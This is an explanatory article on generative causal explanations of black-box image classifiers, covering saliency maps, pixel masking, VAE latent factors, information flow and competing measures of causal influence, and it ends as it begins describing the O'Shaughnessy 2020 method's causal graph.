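# Generative causal explanations of image classifiers: learned latent factors and measures of causal influence

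## What it means to explain a black-box classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, and nobody can tell why they gave a particular answer by reading the learned numbers inside them. Explainable AI is the field that tries to provide such reasons, and generative causal explanation is one of its approaches. Researchers train a second model that generates realistic images from a short list of adjustable quantities, change one quantity at a time, and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

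Take a small network that tells a handwritten 3 from a handwritten 8. For each image it computes a raw score $S_3$ and a raw score $S_8$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A score of 2 for "3" and 0 for "8" gives probabilities of about 88% and 12%. The classifier is a black box in the sense that someone can submit images and read these probabilities without knowing how the network works inside. Some methods also require the gradient, the rate at which each probability changes as each pixel changes.

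An explanation of this network has to be about the network's outputs, including the wrong ones. An 8 has closed loops where a 3 has gaps, but the network may or may not rely on that difference. It might respond to the total amount of ink, since an 8 usually takes more. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) give a causal criterion: an aspect of the data helps explain the classifier if changing that aspect, while the others stay fixed, changes the output. They add that the changed input must be one that could occur. For example, a loan applicant learns nothing from being told that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan.

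These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that they are built after training and do not change the classifier. A global explanation describes what the classifier responds to over a whole dataset, for instance that closing the left-hand gaps of a 3 changes the output to 8, while slant makes no difference. A local explanation accounts for one output, for instance that a particular 3 got 40% for "8" because its lower gap is nearly shut.

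### What a saliency map can and cannot separate

The most familiar local explanation of an image classifier is the saliency map, a heatmap laid over the image in which bright pixels are the ones that count. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, defined the gradient version. If the score for class $c$ were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to any one image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

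$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel (for colour images, the largest absolute value across the channels). Computing it requires a single backward pass through the network, and it applies only to that image and class.

Such maps are quite good at showing where the evidence lies. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with a network trained only on image labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, with five guesses allowed per image, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had full supervision.

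A saliency map shows which pixels matter to a classifier, but not which property of the image it responds to. In the handwritten 8, the stroke that closes the lower loop occupies the same pixels as its thickness and part of its slant. A map that highlights those pixels is equally compatible with a network that responds to closed loops and one that responds to thick strokes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues make this criticism of saliency maps in general. A sharper gradient would not solve this problem, because the map holds one number per pixel, while thickness is a pattern across many pixels.

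*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) applies three gradient-based methods to two face classifiers, one for "big nose" and one for "pointy nose". All the maps highlight the nose, but they don't show that the two classifiers respond in opposite directions when the image changes. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the point, but the mechanism behind it is general.

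Some image properties, such as contrast and overall colour, are not located in particular pixels, which makes them hard to show on a saliency map. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps mentioned legs, tails and outlines far more often as reasons for a classification, while participants without maps more often mentioned background and colour. The maps may have steered people away from considering contrast or overall colour, which may well influence a classifier. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with detectors of synthetic images, where the evidence is a texture statistic spread over the whole image. Heatmaps did poorly on that task, though the paper does not extend this conclusion to other tasks.

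### The trouble with deleting pixels

A second family of methods, which includes the widely used LIME and SHAP, alters the image instead of using the gradient. These methods remove a region, run the classifier again, and measure how far the probability falls. But the removed pixels have to be replaced with something, usually black, grey, blur or noise, and the resulting image is unlike anything in the training data. A fall in the probability could mean that the region mattered, or only that the network behaves erratically on such images.

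Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this second effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived the deletion, and accuracy fell largely because the altered images were unfamiliar to the first network. The retrained networks may have learned to use cues that the first one did not use, but the gap is too large to treat the 0.5% as a measure of lost evidence.

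In medicine, the same effect produces a wrong diagnosis. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, the label changes to "healthy", though the tumour is still visible. The errors consistently favour "healthy", a skew known as missingness bias. The paper also proposes a linear correction to the classifier's raw scores, which takes little compute and improved the rankings that LIME and SHAP produced on the brain scans. If the correction works elsewhere, it weakens the case against masking. It would not solve the problem with the handwritten 8, because the corrected score would still be for a patch and would not separate the effect of the loop from that of thickness.

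The other option is to fill the missing region with plausible content. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) filled it based on its surroundings, using a generative model, which is trained to produce new images resembling its training data. They averaged the classifier's output over many fills. The resulting maps had fewer stray bright spots away from the object, and changing fewer pixels was enough to lower the classifier's score.

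A plausible fill can put back the evidence that was removed, though. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) discuss the well-known example of a network that is supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relies on snow in the background. If the snow is cut out, a good generative model paints it back in, so the evidence is still there. They tested eleven existing ways of replacing pixels and found none that both removed the information and kept the image close to the training distribution.

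The difficulty is that removing a region only shows how the classifier responds to its absence, when the user wants to know how it responds if a digit's loop opens or its stroke thickens. A generative model can test these changes directly if it has one control for the loop and another for the stroke. The user adjusts one control, and the model redraws the whole digit without leaving any region missing.

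### Latent factors and the variational autoencoder

Those controls are latent factors. A latent variable is part of the model but is not recorded in the data, which contains pixels but no measurements of slant or thickness. A generative model with latent factors describes each image as the result of two steps. First, a short code $z$ is drawn from a simple distribution called the prior, and then a function turns the code into an image. For handwritten digits, the code might have eight numbers, while the image has several hundred pixels.

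The usual way to learn such a model is with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains two neural networks together. The decoder turns a code into an image. The encoder takes an image and returns a distribution over likely codes, described by a mean and a spread for each factor. The prior is normally a Gaussian in which the factors are independent and have equal spread.

Ideally one would train the decoder by maximising the probability it gives to the real images, but this requires summing over every code that might have produced each image, and that sum is intractable. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) sets out the substitute, the variational lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds the log-probability of the image and is easy to estimate:

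$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for image $x$, and $p(z)$ is the prior. The first term rewards the model for decoding an image's code into something close to the original. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises the model when $q(z|x)$ differs from the prior. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more.

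That penalty matters for explanation because without it, the encoder could map the images to a few widely separated clusters in code space. Gradually changing a factor would then move the code through the empty regions between clusters, where decoding gives meaningless output (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). With the penalty, the codes of real images fill the region that the prior covers, and the decoder can turn most points in that region into meaningful images. A poor decoder can still produce images as unnatural as any with a black square in it.

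Nothing so far ensures that one factor controls the loop and another the thickness. A code with that property is called disentangled. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that the field has no agreed formal definition of the term, but shares the idea that a change in one underlying factor of the data should change one factor of the code. They also prove that images alone cannot guarantee disentanglement. Suppose a code has two Gaussian factors, one for the loop and one for thickness. If we rotate the plane of codes by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation before it draws, the codes have the same round distribution as before and the images are identical, but each factor now changes both loop and thickness. We cannot tell the two models apart with any amount of unlabelled data.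 The theorem extends this result to any prior with independent factors, even if it is not round.

Despite a proof about arbitrary models, methods could still happen to work in practice, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. They found that the random seed and training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

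Later work looks for extra assumptions that would pin the factors down. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) still starts from the view that statistical independence is too weak to define a factor. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes factors that recur across training runs from factors that match the real sources of variation, and recurrence requires weaker assumptions than a match. The difficulty of pinning factors down is a problem for explaining a classifier, because "the classifier responds to factor 1" is informative only to the extent that factor 1 is well defined. Extra information can help, and O'Shaughnessy and his co-authors use the classifier's own outputs for this purpose.

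### Seeing, setting and mutual information

Saying that a factor changes the output is a causal claim, and ordinary probability has no notation for such claims. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) introduce the missing notation in *Causal Machine Learning* with a standard example about a farmer's sprinkler. The example uses a directed graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The season influences how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both influence whether the pavement is slippery.

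Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dry and wet seasons are equally long. The farmer has the sprinkler on for 90% of dry days and 10% of wet ones. With the sprinkler on, the pavement is slippery half the time in the dry season and 90% of the time in the wet. Someone who walks past and sees the sprinkler on should infer that it is probably the dry season, and the chance of a slippery pavement is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 54%. Someone who goes out and switches it on every day, whatever the season, gets 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%. The second figure describes an intervention, written $do(d)$, which sets a variable from outside and cuts the arrows into it:

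$$p(s\,|\,d)=\sum_t p(t\,|\,d)\,p(s\,|\,d,t) \qquad p(s\,|\,do(d))=\sum_t p(t)\,p(s\,|\,d,t)$$

Here $t$ is the season, $d$ the state of the sprinkler and $s$ the state of the pavement. The two formulas differ only in how they weight the seasons. If the farmer had tossed a coin to decide whether to run the sprinkler, the formulas would give the same result.

The arrows in a causal graph have to come from knowledge of the system. Kaddour and colleagues show that a version of the sprinkler graph with arrows reversed, so that slippery pavements cause rain, can fit the same observations equally well. With a classifier, the arrow from image to output is certain because the program computes the output from the image. The arrows from latent factors to image are likewise correct for the decoder's images, which the decoder computes from those factors. The further claim that real digits came about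 in this way rests on the modeller's assumptions.

What remains is a way to say how much a factor matters. Information theory starts from entropy, the uncertainty in an outcome $Y$:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\ln p(y)$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Let $Y$ be the label, "3" or "8", drawn with the probabilities the classifier gives. If the two are equally likely over the dataset, $H(Y) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. If one label has probability 0.9, the entropy is about 0.325, and a certain outcome has none. Mutual information is the average drop in entropy from learning another variable $U$:

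$$I(U;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(U,Y)}{p(U)\,p(Y)}\right] = H(Y) - H(Y\,|\,U)$$

Suppose half the images have a closed loop, and the classifier gives "8" a probability of 0.9 when the loop is closed and 0.1 when it is open. Knowing whether the loop is closed reduces the entropy of the classifier's output from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats. If a factor left the probability at 0.5 regardless of its value, the mutual information would be zero.

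Mutual information measures how much observing one variable reveals about another, even if the first has no effect on the second. Suppose half the images have thick strokes, and closed loops appear in 80% of the thick digits but only 20% of the thin ones. The classifier ignores thickness and answers "8" for 90% of digits with a closed loop and 10% of those without. A thick stroke then raises the chance of "8" to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and thickness scores 0.12 nats, although redrawing a digit with a thicker pen and the same loop would change nothing. Information flow, the measure that O'Shaughnessy and his co-authors adopted, avoids this problem by computing the same quantity with values that are set by intervention instead of observed.

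## Measuring causal influence with information flow

In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) developed information flow from an analogy with water tracing, in which hydrologists add a dye not normally found in the river and look for it downstream. Information can be traced the same way by injecting random noise at one point in a system. Because the noise starts out unrelated to everything else, any information that another part of the system later shares with it must have come from the point of injection.

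The information flow from a variable $U$ to a variable $V$ is

$$I(U\to V)=\sum_u p(u)\sum_v p(v\,|\,do(u))\,\log\frac{p(v\,|\,do(u))}{\sum_{u'}p(u')\,p(v\,|\,do(u'))}$$

This can be read as an experiment in which the experimenter draws a value $u$ from its usual distribution $p(u)$ and sets $U$ to it by intervention. The term $p(v\,|\,do(u))$ is the probability that $V$ then equals $v$, and the denominator is the probability that $V$ equals $v$ across all settings of $U$ in the experiment. The inner sum is a KL divergence that measures how far the distribution of $V$ under one setting of $U$ is from its distribution across all settings, and the outer sum averages this divergence over the settings. Information flow is therefore the mutual information between $U$ and $V$ in data from a randomised experiment.

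In the handwriting example, suppose that thick strokes and closed loops go together because both depend on the writer's habits. If we redraw digits with a thick pen, half of them still have closed loops, so the chance of "8" is 50%, the same as with a thin pen. The fraction inside the logarithm is therefore always 1, and the flow from thickness to label is zero, whereas mutual information gave 0.12 nats. Closing the loop raises the chance of "8" to 90%, compared with 50% in the mixture, which gives 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats. Opening the loop gives the same value, so the flow from loop to label, which is the average of the two, is also 0.368 nats.

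Often there is a third variable $W$ that the experimenter wants to hold still. Ay and Polani call this imposing $W$, and define

$$I(U\to V\,|\,do(W))=\sum_w p(w)\sum_u p(u\,|\,do(w))\sum_v p(v\,|\,do(u),do(w))\,\log\frac{p(v\,|\,do(u),do(w))}{\sum_{u'}p(u'\,|\,do(w))\,p(v\,|\,do(u'),do(w))}$$

The experimenter now also sets $W$, using its normal frequencies $p(w)$. The values of $U$ occur with the frequencies they have once $W$ is fixed. Using these frequencies for $U$ matters a good deal if $W$ is a cause of $U$, but makes no difference if the two are unrelated.

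Ay and Polani prove that if the flow is positive, there is a directed path from $U$ to $V$ that does not pass through $W$. But the flow can be zero even when such a path exists, which is the main weakness of the measure for explaining classifiers.

### Four small networks

Ay and Polani's examples use base-2 logarithms, so the unit is the bit, which equals ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. Their first network is shaped like a diamond. $W$ is a fair coin flip with value 0 or 1, and $X$ and $Y$ both copy it. $Z$ is 1 if $X$ and $Y$ differ and 0 if they match. Since they always match, $Z$ is always 0.

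Anyone who observes $X$ knows $Y$, so the two share 1 bit of mutual information. But the causal graph has no arrow from $X$ to $Y$, and intervening on $X$ does not change $Y$, so the information flow from $X$ to $Y$ is 0.

The flow from $W$ to $Z$ depends on whether we also fix $Y$. If we set $W$ alone, both copies follow it and cancel, so $Z$ stays at 0 and the flow is zero. If we also fix $Y$, only $X$ follows $W$, so $Z$ changes whenever $W$ does and the flow is 1 bit. Blocking one of the two paths has increased the flow, and Ay and Polani warn for this reason that information does not add up as water does.

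Fixing a variable by intervention can also reduce the information flow. In their second network, half of a message goes directly to the receiver and the other half goes through a relay. If the relay is held fixed, only the half sent directly reaches the receiver.

The third example concerns how much one cause can do when another is in the way. The coin $W$ and its copies $X$ and $Y$ are as before, but $Z$ follows a new rule: it copies $X$ when $X$ and $Y$ match, and is a fresh coin toss when they differ. To find the flow from $X$ to $Z$ with $Y$ imposed, hold $Y$ at 0. Setting $X$ to 0 makes $Z$ certain to be 0. Setting $X$ to 1 makes $Z$ a coin toss. Over both settings, $Z$ is 0 three quarters of the time. The mixture therefore has an entropy of about 0.811 bits, and the average entropy within a setting is half a bit. The difference is

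$$I(X\to Z\,|\,do(Y))=\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac43\approx 0.31\ \text{bits}$$

If $Z$ copied $X$ under all conditions, the flow would be one bit. We cannot tell these two rules apart by observation, because $X$ and $Y$ never differ until someone intervenes. Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Z\,|\,Y)$, is 0 for both. To compute information flow, we therefore need to know the mechanism or be able to run it on combinations of $X$ and $Y$ that do not occur naturally. This is a serious obstacle in most sciences, but less of one with a classifier, which will process any image, though the image must be realistic for the result to mean much.

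The same point applies to systems that change over time, where researchers often use transfer entropy, the information that one series adds to the prediction of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. Ay and Polani compare two pairs of bits. In the first pair, each bit copies the other's last value, and in the second, each bit flips its own. If the bits start different, both pairs alternate in the same way, and transfer entropy is 0 for both. Information flow, however, is 1 bit for the copying pair and 0 for the second pair, whose bits do not interact. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), which applies these ideas to living systems, also treats transfer entropy as a measure of prediction and reserves information flow for the effect of varying a source from outside.

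### The average causal effect and analysis of variance

The most common measure of a cause is much simpler. The average causal effect is the difference that switching a cause on makes to the mean outcome:

$$\mathrm{ACE}(U\to Y)=\mathbb{E}[Y\,|\,do(U=1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\,|\,do(U=0)]$$

Drug trials commonly report the average causal effect, and some explanations based on labelled image concepts also use it. In the handwriting example, closing the loop raises the chance of "8" from 10% to 90%, so the effect is 0.8. When the cause and outcome each have only two values, the average causal effect is zero exactly when the information flow is zero, because the mean of a two-valued outcome determines its whole distribution.

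The average causal effect compares two values of a factor, so it can miss an influence that appears only at a third. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of digits with medium strokes as "8", but only 10% of those with thin or thick strokes. Comparing thin with thick gives an average causal effect of zero, but if the three widths are equally common, the information flow is 0.33 nats. When there are more than two labels, the average causal effect also has to be computed separately for each one, because a mean over "3", "5" and "8" has no meaning.

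Analysis of variance can handle the three stroke widths. It splits the variance of the outcome into a part within groups and a part between them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\,|\,U)]+\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\,|\,U])$$

The second term is the part associated with $U$. It is positive for stroke width because the group means differ, but it is zero if $U$ changes only the spread of the outcome. For example, a switch might leave a needle at 0 when off and move it to −1 or +1 with equal probability when on. The mean is 0 either way, so both older measures give zero. But the switch's position can be determined from the needle's, so the flow is ln 2 nats if the switch is on half the time.

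O'Shaughnessy and colleagues rejected both measures for these reasons. Classifiers and decoders are strongly nonlinear, and the team wanted a measure that captured every kind of dependence between factor and output. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a single cause, a cause that accounts for a share $r$ of the variance has an information flow of $-\tfrac12\ln(1-r)$, so information flow and share of variance always rank causes in the same order.

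### Single, joint and conditional influence

Information flow can also miss some causal influences. Suppose an image contains two squares, each independently black or white with equal probability. A classifier computes the exclusive-or of the colours, outputting "different" if they differ and "same" if they match. Let $U$ be the colour of the left square, $W$ the colour of the right square and $Y$ the classifier's output.

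If we paint the left square black, the answer is "different" when the right square is white, which happens half the time. If we paint it white, the answer is "different" when the right square is black, which also happens half the time. Each answer has a 50% chance whichever color we paint the left square, so its information flow is 0, even though switching its color reverses the answer in every image. The same is true of the right square. The average causal effect and the share of variance are also zero for both squares.

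The influence appears once we take the squares together. Setting both determines the answer completely, so their joint flow is ln 2 nats. It also appears if we hold one square fixed, because the other then decides the answer, and its conditional flow is ln 2. There are thus three different quantities that someone might mean by the influence of a factor:

- Single influence, $I(U\to Y)$, is the effect of setting $U$ while everything else varies as usual.
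- Joint influence, $I(\{U,W\}\to Y)$, is the effect of setting several factors at once.
- Conditional influence, $I(U\to Y\,|\,do(W))$, is the effect of setting $U$ while holding the others fixed.

The squares have no causes inside the model and are independent of each other, so setting their colours and observing them give the same probabilities. We can therefore write the flows as ordinary mutual information. For independent $U$ and $W$, single and conditional influence are related by

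$$I(U;Y\,|\,W)=I(U;Y)+I(U;W\,|\,Y)$$

The information that $U$ carries about the pair $(Y,W)$ can be expanded in two orders, as $I(U;W)+I(U;Y\,|\,W)$ or as $I(U;Y)+I(U;W\,|\,Y)$. Because $U$ and $W$ are independent, $I(U;W)$ is zero, and equating the two expansions gives the identity.

The last term measures how dependent two independent causes become once we know the outcome. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate it with paintings at an auction, which sell if they are beautiful or historically important. If a painting sold and is not historically important, it is probably beautiful, even though beauty and historical importance are unrelated among paintings in general. With the two squares, someone who knows the answer and the left colour can work out the right colour, so the term is ln 2 and accounts for all of the conditional influence. The term is a mutual information, which is never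 negative, so conditional influence is at least as large as single influence when the causes are independent.

The 2020 method divides the latent factors into causal factors $\alpha$, which are meant to influence the classifier, and noncausal factors $\beta$, which only help to reproduce the images. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues considered four ways of scoring $\alpha$. The table gives each score for the two squares, in one case with both colours among the causal factors and in the other with the right square's colour among the noncausal ones. $K$ is the number of causal factors.

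| Score | Formula | Both colours in $\alpha$ | Left in $\alpha$, right in $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | $I(\alpha;Y)$ | ln 2 | 0 |
| Single, averaged | $\frac1K\sum_i I(\alpha_i;Y)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Joint, conditional | $I(\alpha;Y\mid\beta)$ | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Single, conditional, averaged | $\frac1K\sum_i I(\alpha_i;Y\mid\text{all other factors})$ | ln 2 | ln 2 |

Proposition 4 of their paper relates the four scores. Part (c) is the identity above with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in place of $U$ and $W$, so its left side should be the joint conditional score. The printed statement uses the symbol for the single conditional score instead, but the proof derives the correct version. The printed version fails, for example, when there are two causal factors and the output copies one and ignores the other. The single conditional score is then half of ln 2, while the right side is ln 2.

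The main method uses the joint score. Its drawback is that a factor can reverse the classifier's output in every image and still score 0, as in the last column, if its partner is among the noncausal factors. Maximising the score during training discourages this, because moving the partner into $\alpha$ raises the score from 0 to ln 2. That only works if $\alpha$ has room for both factors.

They chose not to condition on $\beta$ because the extra term rewards factors for becoming dependent once the output is known. They did not expect learned factors, which need not match anything a person would name, to show that pattern. This is a reasonable preference about what kind of factors to learn, but the left square still affects the answer.

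### The objections of Janzing and colleagues

In *Quantifying Causal Influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) worked in the opposite order, first stating what a measure of an arrow's strength should satisfy and then looking for one that did. They gave five postulates for an arrow from $U$ to $Y$:

- P0, the causal Markov condition: if the arrow has zero strength, the graph without it must still fit the observed probabilities.
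- P1, mutual information: if $U$ and $Y$ are the only variables, the strength equals $I(U;Y)$.
- P2, locality: the strength depends only on how $Y$ responds to its direct causes and on how often each combination of those causes occurs. It does not matter what produced the combinations.
- P3, the quantitative Markov condition: the strength is at least the mutual information between $U$ and $Y$ given the other direct causes of $Y$.
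- P4, heredity: if a set of arrows has zero strength together, so does every arrow in it.

To test information flow, they used an exclusive-or whose inputs are linked. $W$ is a fair coin, $U$ is a copy of $W$ with occasional errors, and $Y$ is 1 when $U$ and $W$ differ. The flow from $U$ to $Y$ can be computed with or without intervening to set $W$, and they found problems with both versions.

Without imposing $W$, the flow is 0, because $W$ is still a fair coin when we set $U$, and so $Y$ is too. But the arrow is needed, because for a known $W$ the observed values of $Y$ depend on $U$, which would be impossible without it. The zero flow therefore violates P0 and P3.

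With $W$ imposed, the flow depends on which input causes the other. Suppose the copy is wrong 10% of the time. If $W$ causes $U$, then $U$ still matches $W$ 90% of the time when $W$ is held fixed, and the flow is 0.325 nats. If instead $U$ is the coin and $W$ is the faulty copy, every combination of inputs is as common as before and $Y$ follows the same rule. But holding $W$ fixed now has no effect on $U$, which remains a fair coin, so the flow rises to 0.693 nats. This dependence on the causal direction between the inputs violates P2.

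Janzing and colleagues also consider the limit of perfect copying. If $W$ causes $U$, holding $W$ fixed also fixes $U$, so $U$ has no variation and the flow falls to 0. The output $Y$ is always 0 in this limit, but only because the two inputs cancel. If someone cut the connection from $U$, the gate could no longer output 0 for both values of $W$. They conclude that a satisfactory measure should give that connection nonzero strength.

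Their alternative is to measure what happens when the connection breaks. Cut the arrow from $U$ to $Y$ and feed the loose end with random values that have the same frequencies as $U$ but no relation to anything else. The strength is the KL divergence between the original probabilities and those after the cut:

$$\mathfrak{C}_{U\to Y}=\sum_{u,w,y}p(u,w,y)\,\ln\frac{p(y\,|\,u,w)}{\sum_{u'}p(u')\,p(y\,|\,u',w)}$$

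Consider a vaccine that works poorly in the elderly, who also ask for it more often. Cutting the arrow from wanting the vaccine to infection amounts to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. The causal strength of the arrow measures how much this would change who becomes infected. In the exclusive-or example with perfect copying, the cut makes a constant output equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the strength is ln 2.

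For explaining a classifier, what matters most is their Theorem 4, which splits the strength into two parts:

$$\mathfrak{C}_{U\to Y}=I(U;Y\,|\,W)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\,|\,w)\,\|\,p_{\text{cut}}(y\,|\,w)\big)$$

When $U$ and $W$ are independent, the second part is zero, so the strength equals the conditional mutual information. If neither cause has any parents, the flow with $W$ imposed has the same value. The objection about reversing the arrow between the inputs no longer applies, since there is no such arrow, and neither does the one about perfect copying. The latent factors in the 2020 method are independent and have no parents, so they meet these conditions. The first objection still applies to them. In the example of the two squares, the inputs are independent, and the single flow from each is 0 even though the arrow is necessary. The only part of the 2013 critique that still holds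 in this setting is therefore its argument for using conditional influence instead of single influence.

The arrow-cutting measure cannot replace information flow outright, because a latent factor has no direct arrow to the classifier's output. It affects the image, which affects the output. If we measured the arrow from factor to image, a factor for slant would score highly even if the classifier ignored slant. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose information flow partly because it applies to any two variables, however many steps lie between them.

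Cutting arrows one at a time also hides redundancy. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a sender who repeats a message over several wires to a receiver who takes a majority vote. With three wires, cutting any one makes no difference, so each has zero strength, though together they carry the whole message. Single flow and conditional flow fail in the same way. This particular case cannot arise with independent factors, because they cannot be copies of one another.

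Janzing and colleagues wrote that the choice of measure may depend on the purpose, and did not claim that measures violating their postulates are inappropriate. Researchers have still not settled on one measure. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) points out that probability theory has a universal definition of independence, but no single number for the strength of a dependence is accepted across contexts. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) still uses arrow-cutting, applying it to graphs of hidden variables behind social survey answers and averaging the strength of each arrow over many plausible models.

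### How often to make each setting

Information flow weights each setting of a factor by how often it normally occurs, so it depends on the dataset as well as the classifier. If 10% of digits had closed loops instead of half, the flow from loop to label would fall from 0.368 to 0.146 nats without any change in the classifier.

Effective information, which *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) uses, avoids this by applying every setting equally often. It would remain at 0.368 nats. Channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any choice of frequencies can produce, is also 0.368 nats in this example. Janzing and colleagues preferred the observed frequencies in their 2013 paper because capacity can depend heavily on rare values with little data. That seems right for explaining how a classifier behaves on a given dataset. Someone worried about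 how it will handle unfamiliar images has more reason to use effective information or channel capacity.

*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) requires the user to specify the frequency of each setting as part of the measure. Its causal information gain is the ordinary entropy of $Y$ minus the average entropy that remains after setting $U$. This equals information flow if $U$ and $Y$ have no common cause and each setting of $U$ comes with its usual frequency. The two measures differ in Ay and Polani's diamond, where $W$ is a common cause of $X$ and $Z$. There, $Z$ is always 0 and has no entropy, but setting $X by a coin toss breaks its match with $Y$ and makes $Z$ random. The gain from $X$ to $Z$ is therefore −1 bit, while the information flow is 0. A negative value makes sense for control, since interfering with $X$ made $Z$ less predictable. The follow-up,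 *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024), also rejects the average causal effect as a measure of control.

### Correlated causes and shared credit

Correlated causes also make it hard to divide the credit for an outcome. In the handwriting example, thickness and loop together provide 0.368 nats of mutual information about the label. If we count thickness first, we attribute 0.12 nats to it and only 0.25 to the loop.

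One remedy is to merge values that the mechanism cannot distinguish before calculating information flow. This classifier treats thick and thin strokes identically, so they become a single value, which carries no information. Thickness then gets 0 and the loop gets the full 0.368 nats, so the parts still add up to the total. But the remedy is fragile, because if the classifier responded even slightly to thickness, thick and thin would count as different values and thickness would again get roughly 0.12 nats.

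*Directed Information* (2026) describes a two-step procedure that first identifies the common causes and adjusts for them, then measures the strength of each remaining relation by conditional mutual information. When a decoder draws its factors independently, there is nothing to adjust for, so only the second step is needed.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) measures where the uncertainty in an outcome originates, which information flow does not isolate. In its example, a late train delays a second train, which in turn delays a third. Information flow from the second train to the third includes the delay that the second inherited from the first, while the intrinsic contribution counts only the delay that the second added. To compute this contribution, one writes the outcome as a function of independent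 noise terms, one per variable, and measures how much uncertainty about the outcome disappears when one term becomes known. That amount depends on which other terms are already known, so the method averages over all the orders in which one could learn them, giving what economists call a Shapley value.

For the two squares, learning the left colour first removes no uncertainty, and learning it second removes ln 2 nats. The average is half of ln 2, about 0.347 nats, and the two squares' shares sum to the entropy of the answer. This average is a sensible compromise between single and conditional influence. It also avoids a difficulty that the same paper finds in information flow, which can change abruptly under the natural rule of imposing every cause of $U$. If $W$ has a very faint effect on $U$, the rule imposes $W$ and gives the left square nearly ln 2 nats. Without that effect, the rule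 does not impose $W$, and the value is 0.

A drawback of intrinsic contribution is that it depends on details that probabilities do not determine. We could model the digit classifier's randomness as a 10% chance of reversing the correct answer, or as a random threshold between 0 and 1 that the probability of "8" has to exceed. Both models give the same output probabilities. The loop's intrinsic contribution is 0.53 nats in the first model and 0.46 in the second, while its information flow is 0.368 in both. If a classifier outputs only probabilities, we have no basis for choosing between the two models.

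Several recent papers divide influence further into a part that causes share redundantly, a part unique to each, and a synergistic part that exists only in combination. The influence of the two squares is entirely synergistic. *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025) makes this division from observed data alone. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) argues that a causal division has to start from interventions. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) illustrates the difference with a simulation of interacting random walkers. As interaction strengthened, synergy fell in observed data but rose under intervention, because the walkers' existing correlations had hidden the effect. Independent latent factors have no such correlations, but the number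 of terms in the division grows faster than exponentially with the number of causes, so a full division is practical only for a handful of factors.

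## The 2020 method: learning factors that change a classifier's output

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues train the decoder partly to increase the information flow from a few chosen latent factors to the classifier's output, so that these factors strongly influence it. One could instead measure the flow from each factor after training and pick the largest, but including the flow in training lets the classifier help determine what the factors are, which images alone cannot do.

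### The causal graph

The method rests on a graph with three levels:

$$\{\alpha,\beta\}\;\to\;X\;\to\;Y$$

$\alpha$ contains $K$ causal factors and $\beta$ contains $L$ noncausal ones. The generative mapping $g$ turns them into an image $X$, and the classifier assigns the image a label $Y$. For handwritten 3s and 8s, $\alpha$ might be a single number that controls how closed the loops are, while $\beta$ covers slant, thickness and other aspects of style.

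O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose the graph on three principles:

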